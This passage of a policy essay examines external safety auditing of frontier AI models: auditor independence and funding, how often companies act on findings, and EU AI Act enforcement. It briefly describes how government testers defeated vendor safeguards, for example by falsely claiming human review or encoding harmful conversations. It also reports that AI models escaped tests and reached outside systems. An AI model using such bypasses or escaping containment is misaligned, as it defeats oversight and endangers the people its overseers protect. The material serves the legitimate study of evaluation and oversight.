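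Both pressures could affect the same evaluator. It might exaggerate what a model can do, because that attracts attention, and be too lenient about the company's safeguards, because that protects its access. Leicht offers no measurements, and some later work doesn't fit his argument. For example, METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report agreed that the risk was low but criticised the company's evidence. His concern about shared funders has more support, since the study of system cards found the same concentration.

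Outside auditors may also share a company's blind spots, which rules about money don't address. Kalkar and colleagues note that qualified evaluators overlap heavily with the companies' staff and contractors, and that the two groups often share friends and ideas about which risks matter. An audit team therefore needs people from other backgrounds too.

### What "independent" means in the White House accord

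These questions will soon matter in practice because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement follows the voluntary accord they reached with the White House in September.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could say it had kept its promise whether it hired experts with no other ties to it and let them look wherever they liked, or hired the firm that designed its safety controls, agreed on a narrow scope and published a favourable report.

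Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit if companies had to hire accredited firms. But anyone can check her main criticism by seeing whether the accord contains these definitions. Her interest is more relevant to the remedy, because formal qualifications tend to favour established audit firms over small research groups, which may understand the models better. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have expertise the other lacks, and that neither is automatically qualified to assess everything.

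### Remedies for dependence

Most of the proposed remedies come from other industries. Many of the people proposing them work for organisations that carry out or promote independent evaluation, so they have a stake in the outcome too.

| Remedy | How it would work for Marlow and Calder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An outside body tests Calder's staff and methods before it can audit Marlow | Experts haven't agreed on what an AI auditor must be able to do |
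| Cooling-off periods | Calder's lead auditor can't have worked for Marlow recently or go there soon afterwards | Excludes some of the few people who know the technology well |
| Ban on consulting | Calder can't design a filter and then audit it | Calder still depends on Marlow for its audit fee |
| Pooled fund | AI companies pay into a fund, which pays Calder | Companies can stop paying unless a law compels them |
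| Payment by an insurer | Marlow's insurer hires Calder to find out how risky Tern is | The insurer may care only about the losses it covers |
| Assigned auditors | An outside body chooses Calder, and Marlow can object only to a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise | There may be few suitable auditors to choose from |
| Auditor of auditors | Inspectors repeat some of Calder's work and can withdraw its accreditation | The inspectors need scarce experts too |

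Accreditation mostly addresses incompetence. Kalkar and colleagues propose accrediting organisations for specific kinds of work, so that a firm good at testing AI tutors couldn't automatically audit a model's hacking ability. They also suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which test their analysts with samples whose contents the examiner already knows. Where possible, the examiner mixes these samples into ordinary work so that the analysts don't know which cases are tests.

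In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data. An accreditation body could use such exercises to test what an auditor can detect, though an auditor that finds a planted flaw may still miss an unintended one.

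Cooling-off periods are more difficult in AI than in accounting because there are fewer people to replace those they exclude. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who recently left an AI company could do a narrow technical job on an audit but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company. Even this simple rule is hard to follow, because many AI experts own shares in private companies and can't easily sell them. Audit firms also shouldn't depend on one client for too much of their income. Rules in other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15%, but a specialist firm may be unable to meet it when only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

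AI companies could pay evaluators through a pooled fund instead of directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, and cites Enron as a warning about financial dependence. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar plan in more detail, in which every company that needs an evaluation would pay a compulsory fee based on the amount of work involved. A separate administrator would invite evaluators to submit plans, reject those that were technically inadequate or insecure, and only then compare the costs of the rest. It would pay the chosen evaluator as the work progressed, whatever the findings. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

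The legal duty to pay is important to this plan because a voluntary AI fund would leave evaluators dependent on the companies' goodwill. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a similar trust. The trust began with $130 million that Meta can't take back, but the board depends on Meta to add more. A compulsory AI fund would give its administrator a lot of power, so the companies and evaluators shouldn't control the administrator's appointment, and somebody should audit its accounts.

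An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so Brundage and colleagues think insurers are natural buyers of audits. But an insurer's liability ends at the limit of its policy, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether. Insurers may pay for careful audits of a customer-service tool that could give out private data and take much less interest in the risk of a pandemic, because a pandemic would bankrupt them anyway.

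None of these ways of paying helps if Marlow can refuse the auditor access. METR's access at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, for example, depend on agreements with those companies. An assigned auditor with a guaranteed fee also needs a guaranteed right of access to the relevant models, records and people.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a body like the PCAOB for AI, with the power to accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve the body's standards, but the body could pay more than a government agency and change its methods faster. Its inspectors might give a second team the same access Calder had and see whether that team reached the same conclusions. To keep AI companies and audit firms from controlling the body, many of its board members would come from outside both industries.

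There is little direct evidence for choosing among these remedies. Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend a particular way of paying auditors for this reason, though in January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year. The Gujarat trial gives some reason to combine several remedies, since its successful package included assignment, central payment and checks on the auditors. A pilot could try the same combination on a few AI releases and compare the reports with those of auditors the companies chose.

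### Are there enough qualified people?

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI already occupy a good share of METR's and Apollo's staff.

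Auditing every model released by six leading companies might take roughly 60 full-time auditors. Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading company's releases at about two months. If all six companies release models at that rate, and each audit takes ten people two months, as Calder's audit of Tern does, the 36 audits a year would need 720 months of work.

Sixty is well below a few hundred, so basic audits of the leading companies seem feasible. Brundage and colleagues similarly think the field could probably cover most companies at the lower assurance levels but not at the highest. But the estimate leaves out monitoring after release, repeat tests, inspecting auditors and every smaller company. Many of the few hundred also work for governments or spend their time on research. They are not interchangeable either, because an expert in bioweapons can't fill in for someone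 who knows how to find an undisclosed training run.

Existing professions could supply some of the missing people. Security testers and accounting firms already examine other companies' controls and could work under a lead auditor alongside AI researchers. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training university researchers, who have many of the technical skills and might welcome the income. Kalkar and colleagues add that an audit of an AI tutor, for example, needs someone who understands schools.

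Governments have started to help on a small scale. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes an £11 million British fund for new ways of checking AI systems, part of a government plan to build up a market for outside assurance. California will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, which should at least show how many there are.

The shortage of auditors is a reason to start with the most dangerous models and extend any requirement as more auditors qualify. A government that waited for enough auditors before requiring any audits might wait a long time, because training takes time and few people will train for a job that companies can decline to pay for.

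## Do companies act on what outside evaluators find?

A company may not act on an auditor's findings, even when the auditor is independent and competent and the findings are correct. Suppose Calder tells Marlow in July that Tern is better at hacking than Marlow's own test showed. Marlow could retest the model, strengthen the filter or delay the release. It could also do nothing, because the contract lets Calder report its findings but doesn't require Marlow to respond to them.

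### What the public record shows

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, counted how often companies publicly respond to outside evaluators' findings. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about the most capable models and narrowed these down in stages.

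| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse: test results about an identifiable model or developer that may point to a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own published safety frameworks | 211 |
| Significant: adverse findings that also met criteria for significant risk set in advance | 179 |
| Significant, with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |
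| Significant, without such a response | 154 (86.0%) |

To count as "specific and proportionate", a response had to be a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

Governments did little more. The study found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of these cases involved binding action.

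The 86% figure describes the public record, and companies may have done more than they published. Marlow might fix a filter without announcing it, because an announcement could help attackers or because its lawyers don't want to admit that an outsider found a hazard. It might also have already discovered the weakness itself, or repaired it in the next model without crediting anyone. All of these cases would count as no response, as would a convincing public argument that the finding was wrong, since such an argument is not a mitigation.

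The count can also make companies look more responsive than they are, because it includes announced fixes whether or not they work. Stephen Casper, listed first on the study, is not neutral, as he has argued in several other papers for giving outside evaluators more access. But the team set its risk criteria in advance, which left it less room to pick convenient cases.

These figures show only that companies publicly responded to 14% of the significant findings. If they also quietly fixed half of the other 154, they would have acted on about 57%. The Belfer Center study similarly finds limited public evidence that companies respond consistently in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This lack of evidence is a problem even if the repairs took place, because a hospital deciding whether to keep using Tern can't rely on repairs it doesn't know about.

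Companies already hold most of the data needed to show whether they act on outside evaluators' findings. For each finding, an investigator would need to know when the company heard of it, what it decided, when any change reached customers and what happened when someone repeated the original test. A random sample of findings would be enough. If companies opened their records on 50 of the 154 findings and half had led to a fix, the share for all 154 would probably be between about 39% and 61%.

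Evaluators could partly check whether a company acted on a finding, without its permission, by trying published attacks on the models customers use now. But an attack might have stopped working because the company had replaced the model. Only the company's internal records could show whether it fixed the problem because of the finding.

### Problems that companies fixed

Some of the most detailed public accounts of fixes concern problems that government testers found. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described the changes they had made because of this testing.

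OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. When UK AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

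The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, fix how it enforced its policies, or train its filters further. OpenAI also closed gaps that let dangerous material in or out without triggering moderation. By the end, developing an attack that worked on every request required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

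After OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, CAISI found two flaws in it. CAISI's team first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

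Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes weaknesses that testers found in its filters before and after release. In one attack, testers got material past the filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Another attack encoded harmful conversations in a way the filters didn't recognise, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness.

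OpenAI also widened its monitoring of AI agents inside the company after an outside review in 2026.

Companies choose which of these stories to tell, and they have little reason to publicise a finding they ignored. Still, the UK AI Security Institute welcomed both companies' accounts, and the repairs are specific enough to be credible. But the repairs addressed technical flaws that the companies wanted to remove as much as the testers did. A company gives up much more when it acts on a finding that it should delay a model for three months, or that nobody can tell whether the model is misaligned, so these examples are a poor guide to how companies treat such findings.

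Even when a company responds to a finding, outsiders may not learn whether the fix worked. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the British institute needed six hours to develop the attack that defeated GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, and that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

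### Who has to prove what?

Some critics think the burden of proof should be on companies, which can usually build and release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Outside evaluators take on that job, often with public or charitable money and in some cases, as *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found, with money from developers they help evaluate. Prominent AI researchers warned in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and experts still disagree about how likely that is. The critics think a company that wants to take such a risk should first have to prove that its work is safe.

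The burden of proof can decide the outcome even when everyone agrees on the evidence. Calder's biologists tried 300 times to get Tern's help with a biological weapon and failed every time, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. If Calder has to prove that Tern is dangerous, it has failed, and Marlow can sell the model. But if Marlow has to prove that Tern is safe, it can't sell the model, because a possible success rate of 1% is far too high.

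The critics also think that evaluation can do harm. They argue that test results don't constrain a company unless something, such as a law, requires it to act on them, and that people who might have campaigned for one are designing tests instead. They also say that a company can quote a clean result to reassure people.

Evaluators can reply that such a law would depend on their work. A government can't enforce a ban on dangerous abilities unless somebody knows how to measure them, and legislators may be more willing to act if methods and trained people already exist. The UK AI Security Institute says that evaluations help governments understand emerging risks, and that repeating them lets governments track models' abilities and safeguards and adjust their policies.

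American drug law developed in roughly this way. From 1938, a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could normally start selling the drug if the Food and Drug Administration didn't object within 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had injured thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug worked and to get the agency's explicit approval before selling it. By then the agency had been reviewing new drugs for more than twenty years. But it took a disaster to change the law, so evaluators of foundation models can't assume that good methods will be enough to change it.

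The Belfer figures partly support the critics. If the main purpose of evaluation is to prompt governments to act, one binding action from 211 adverse findings is a poor result. It is much harder to know whether the same people would have achieved more by campaigning. Testing would also still be necessary if the burden of proof changed, because Marlow would need many of the same tests to argue that Tern was safe.

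Nobody can yet prove that a highly capable model is safe, so applying the critics' rule strictly would stop companies from developing such models. Some critics want that. People who don't could still accept much of the objection, because it counts against testing without consequences, and a government can attach consequences to findings without halting development.

### What turns a finding into a correction?

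English food hygiene law lets inspectors require restaurants to fix the problems they find. If an inspector finds raw chicken stored above the salad, she can serve a notice listing what is wrong, what the owner must do and the deadline, which must be at least 14 days away. The owner can appeal, but ignoring the notice is an offence, and the inspector can return to check the kitchen. If there is an imminent risk to health, she can close the restaurant at once. The local council must then apply to a court within three days, and must compensate the owner if the court finds that there was no such risk.

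An inspector's finding leads to a correction because the law requires the company to respond, sets a deadline, and provides for re-inspection and the authority to stop sales. A Belfer Center study compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that similar formal mechanisms could make AI companies respond more consistently. Current laws only partly give AI regulators these powers.

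A duty to respond can be useful even if nobody can force the recipient to agree. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to act on its recommendations. But when it makes one to the transportation secretary, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days, with a timetable for whatever the department accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The board publishes the status of its recommendations, including whether it considers a response unacceptable. A similar register for AI would save researchers from having to search companies' announcements to find out what happened to 154 findings.

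Charnock and colleagues propose a version of this for evaluators working inside AI companies. A senior employee responsible for safety would be accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. The company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and how, then give regular updates on its progress. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including any recommendations the company hadn't addressed. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that failed, they would eventually go to a government agency.

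These steps would put pressure on a company, but most still depend on its cooperation. METR, for example, could criticise the evidence in Anthropic's risk report but couldn't require the company to improve it.

Repair deadlines have to fit the problem. OpenAI needed a day to fix the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but Marlow might need three weeks to retrain a filter and several months to change how it approves releases. If a repair isn't due until the next annual audit, Marlow may have replaced the model by then. But a deadline that is too short can lead to a hurried repair that creates a new weakness.

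Somebody therefore has to retest the product. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the company would send a record of its corrections and the reasons for them to the evaluator and the body that supervises it. The evaluator would then retest the product for the settings where people use it and look for related problems that the corrections had caused. To retest Marlow's filter, Calder would need new attacks as well as the old ones, and it should check that a hospital's security staff can still do legitimate work. If the release of GPT-5.5 had depended on such a retest, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to solve the configuration problem first.

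Companies would find a regulator's other powers harder to ignore if it could also stop sales. Most American meat needs a federal mark of inspection before anyone can sell it, so inspectors can stop a plant's sales by withholding the mark. A regulator could stop sales of Tern just as quickly, because the model runs on Marlow's servers. But a hospital might depend on Tern, so the regulator should also be able to impose narrower restrictions, such as disconnecting the web browser. An order to stop sales would not recover weights that a company had published or a thief had copied. It also wouldn't affect a model that only Marlow's employees use, unless the regulator's authority covered internal use.

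Customers who know about a problem can apply a milder form of the same pressure. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving each customer the findings relevant to its use of a model without revealing the developer's secrets. A hospital that learned of a serious flaw could then stop using Tern, and Marlow would lose money even without a government order.

Stronger powers could make companies less open with evaluators, because any weakness found might delay a sale. The British institute found many of OpenAI's weaknesses because the company voluntarily shared prototypes and models with some guardrails removed. A regulator that can stop sales therefore also needs a legal right to see the relevant models and records.

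The agency with this authority would also need protection from political pressure. CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the US Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government might play down a dangerous finding about a company it wants to succeed, or exaggerate a minor problem at one it dislikes. A quick court review, like the one after a restaurant closure, would help a company challenge an unjustified order. It wouldn't help if the agency ignored a serious danger, so evaluators also need to be free to publish what they find.

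## What does European Union law require?

Under EU law, the European Commission can demand records from a foundation model's provider, examine the model, fine the provider and, in serious cases, take the model off the market. But a provider doesn't need permission to release a model, and the AI Act doesn't require an external audit of it. Under a voluntary code, most leading providers have promised outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with exceptions.

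### The 2023 negotiations

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that covered every foundation model. Each provider would have needed a quality management system and would have had to show that it had found and reduced foreseeable risks, through methods "such as" the involvement of independent experts. Expert involvement was only an example of a good method, so a provider could probably have complied without it.

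Spain then held the Council presidency and negotiated for the member states. In October it circulated a plan with stricter rules for fewer models. Only "very capable" models would have faced regular attacks by outside red teams and checks by independent auditors. The milder Spanish proposal that Akin Gump summarised would also have accepted internal red teams.

France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules of either kind. In a joint paper in November they argued, much as Google had, that the risk lies in how people use AI and not in the technology. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits. There would be no penalties at first, though repeated breaches might lead to them later. The three governments worried about burdening European developers, such as Mistral in France and Aleph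 Alpha in Germany.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. They kept Spain's stricter tier for the most capable models and, as the three governments wanted, left much of the detail to a code. Parliament got binding duties backed by fines, but the deal dropped the quality management system it had wanted for models and made outside testing optional. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

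### High-risk systems

Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system only from providers of high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Tern has no single purpose, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. If the software firm's hospital tool decides which emergency patients doctors see first, the firm needs a quality management system for the tool. Marlow needs one only if it sells a high-risk system itself, but it must give the firm documentation about Tern's abilities and limits.

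This division makes sense for risks that depend on the hospital, but less sense for malware, because a criminal who asks Tern to write malware isn't using a high-risk system.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment by one of two main routes. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the Act's other requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The provider does not have to show any of this to outsiders unless an authority asks.

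In the other route, a notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the evidence doesn't satisfy the notified body, it can ask for more tests or run its own. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable way of verifying compliance has failed. If the provider passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then audits the provider periodically.

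| Type of high-risk system | Route |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other stand-alone uses | Internal control |
| Biometrics, such as recognising faces | Internal control or a notified body if the provider fully applies the official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | The existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body |

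Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act relies mostly on self-assessment. A notified body that reviews paperwork can also miss what happens in the factory, as in the case of PIP's breast implants.

None of these requirements applies yet. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Providers can already follow EN 18286, the European standard for quality management systems, but the duty it supports will not apply for another year.

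The Omnibus mainly concerns AI systems, not the duties of model providers. The European Commission said its proposal would have the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises foundation models, also supervise systems built on them. A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model would then deal with one regulator instead of a different one in each country.

### Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then:

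- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers.

Article 55 doesn't specify who must do the testing. Recital 114 allows "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, so a provider could apparently comply by using only its own red team.

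One could argue otherwise, because internal testing alone might not be "appropriate" for a very dangerous model. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* leans towards this view, calling outside evaluators a key element of managing systemic risk and citing Article 55's duty to assess and reduce such risks. But that duty doesn't mention outsiders, and no court seems to have ruled on the point.

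Following a harmonised European standard would give a provider a presumption of conformity, but for now most large providers rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance. *Article 55* requires a provider that uses neither to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

### From the first draft of the Code to the last

Independent experts wrote the Code with comments from companies, governments and campaign groups. The first draft, from November 2024, would have committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The draft named the AI Office as one possible tester.

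In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set out 16 commitments for providers of the riskiest models. It dropped the performance indicators and told readers not to expect them in the final version. It kept a separate commitment on independent external assessors but exempted models that were safe enough.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) followed in July. Its Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments. The requirement for outside evaluation before release moved to an appendix, but signatories still must meet it. They must also let outsiders test the model after release.

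| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified and independent, with expertise in the risk | An "adequate number", chosen by published criteria |
| Access | Whatever the tests need, which can include the model's internal calculations, its unedited reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | Free access to the most capable version on sale, its reasoning, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards |
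| Time | At least 20 business days is usually a sign of adequate time | No fixed period |
| Exemptions | A similarly safe model; no qualified evaluator found | A similarly safe model |

The access terms for tests before release are generous by the standards of the field. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists activations and gradients among what evaluators may get, and these allow much of the white-box testing that companies seldom permit. Twenty business days is also twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. But "adequate access" depends on the test, so a provider could argue that black-box access is enough for a particular test.

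### The two exemptions

A model is "similarly safe" if it poses no greater risk of a particular kind than a reference model that has already been through the Code's process or was on sale before the Code existed. The provider compares the two models' benchmark scores, designs and likely uses. It must also know the reference model well, so Marlow could cite one of its own earlier models but not a secret Petrel model.

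This exemption saves scarce experts from retesting every minor version. It should rarely cover a company's new flagship, because a model that is better at hacking than all its predecessors isn't similarly safe in that respect. The exemption's weakness is that the provider makes the comparison, and benchmarks can miss differences between models. Marlow's own test of Tern, for example, understated what the model could do with better tools.

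The other exemption applies if a provider can't find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, some providers will search in good faith and find none, but a provider could also make its search fail by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. To detect this, the AI Office would have to examine the terms offered as well as the result of the search.

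The AI Office is working out what "qualified" and "independent" mean. It presented a scoring system for evaluators to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026, and published a European Commission report on the workshop in October. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office describes these as its current views, which may change, but they still go further than the White House accord.

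### What signatories must do after the tests

Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer be valid. The report includes all the relevant test results, with at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, chosen at random so that the signatory can't pick the ones that look best. The signatory must also explain whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision, and attach their reports where confidentiality allows. The AI Office can then question the release, but the signatory doesn't have to wait for its approval.

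Signatories also promise to continue developing, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin, by criteria they set themselves. Once a year, or sooner after certain events, they must assess whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. Homewood and colleagues wanted independent reviewers to answer these two questions, but under the Code the provider can answer both itself.

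The Code calls for external evaluation of the model but does not require a full external audit of the company. It also requires signatories to have much of what a quality management system would contain, including documented procedures, incident records and people with assigned responsibilities for risk. In October 2026, the European Commission published a checklist for assigning those responsibilities.

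After release, signatories must monitor the model and update the Model Report when its argument weakens. For their most capable models, they normally update it at least every six months. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are similar to those for high-risk systems.

A signatory may not train on an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. It also may not sue evaluators, close their accounts or otherwise retaliate because of their tests or findings, provided that the evaluators follow certain rules. For example, evaluators can't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data or use a finding as a threat. They must also follow the signatory's procedure for disclosing weaknesses, but it can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase the danger.

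This is close to the safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues recommended, but it covers only the evaluators a signatory selects. A researcher whom Marlow turned down would still risk losing their account.

### Who signed?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the full Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The original list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

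Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from Article 55. It has to persuade the Commission by other means that it complies, and could try to do so with internal tests alone. A signatory's adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but the Commission can hold signatories to specific promises, which is easier than arguing about what "state of the art" means.

### The Commission as examiner

The European Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. It may do so when a provider's documents don't show whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the EU's panel of scientific experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out how these evaluations work.

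The Commission must first specify what access it needs and by when. It can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, and for permission to change the model's state during a test. It can get as much access as the provider's employees have. METR gets similar access at Anthropic, but by agreement. The Commission can also order a provider to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. If the Commission did this while examining Tern, Marlow couldn't learn from its own servers which weakness the evaluators suspected.

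The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Before appointing them, it considers whether they share ownership, management, staff or money with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment. These rules could cause difficulty because METR and Apollo Research, which know the most capable models best, have agreements with the companies that build them. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude such evaluators, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience.

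Experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission checks their security before it appoints them. Secrets also need protection from competitors if the case leads to a fine. If the Commission's file on Marlow contained documents from Petrel, Marlow's staff would see redacted versions, while a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally read the originals.

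The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider broke the law. It doesn't then have to go to court, though the provider can challenge the order.

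Staffing may limit how often the Commission uses these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. The UK's AI Security Institute has far more, although it can't compel anyone. Outside experts can make up some of the difference, but companies draw on the same small pool.

### Enforcement since August 2026

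The model rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explained some of these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen didn't say which companies had to answer. More than 30 companies received separate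 requests about copyright.

The question about recommendations is particularly useful because the Belfer Center study could not determine how often companies quietly act on outside findings. The Commission can now demand that information, and a company that ignores a formal request risks a fine. Outsiders will benefit only if the Commission publishes at least a summary of the answers.

The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. It may need them because companies don't always report what they should. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

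In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that it had not previously raised this possibility in connection with specific incidents. In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and Claude's access to three outside organisations. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

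As of early December, the Commission doesn't seem to have announced any fine, recall or compulsory evaluation under these powers. Four months is a short time for an investigation. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told his readers that information requests alone can't enforce the Act, as Soares reports. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the law, thinks the powers are adequate but that the AI Office lacks resources and political support.

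### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The incidents behind the October requests happened during tests, and whether the duties apply at that stage is a harder legal question than staffing. Soares quotes the Commission as saying that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code likewise requires signatories to manage risk during development and internal use.

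The Act is less clear. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception was meant for planned trials, not for an agent that escapes from a closed test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models that aren't yet on the market.

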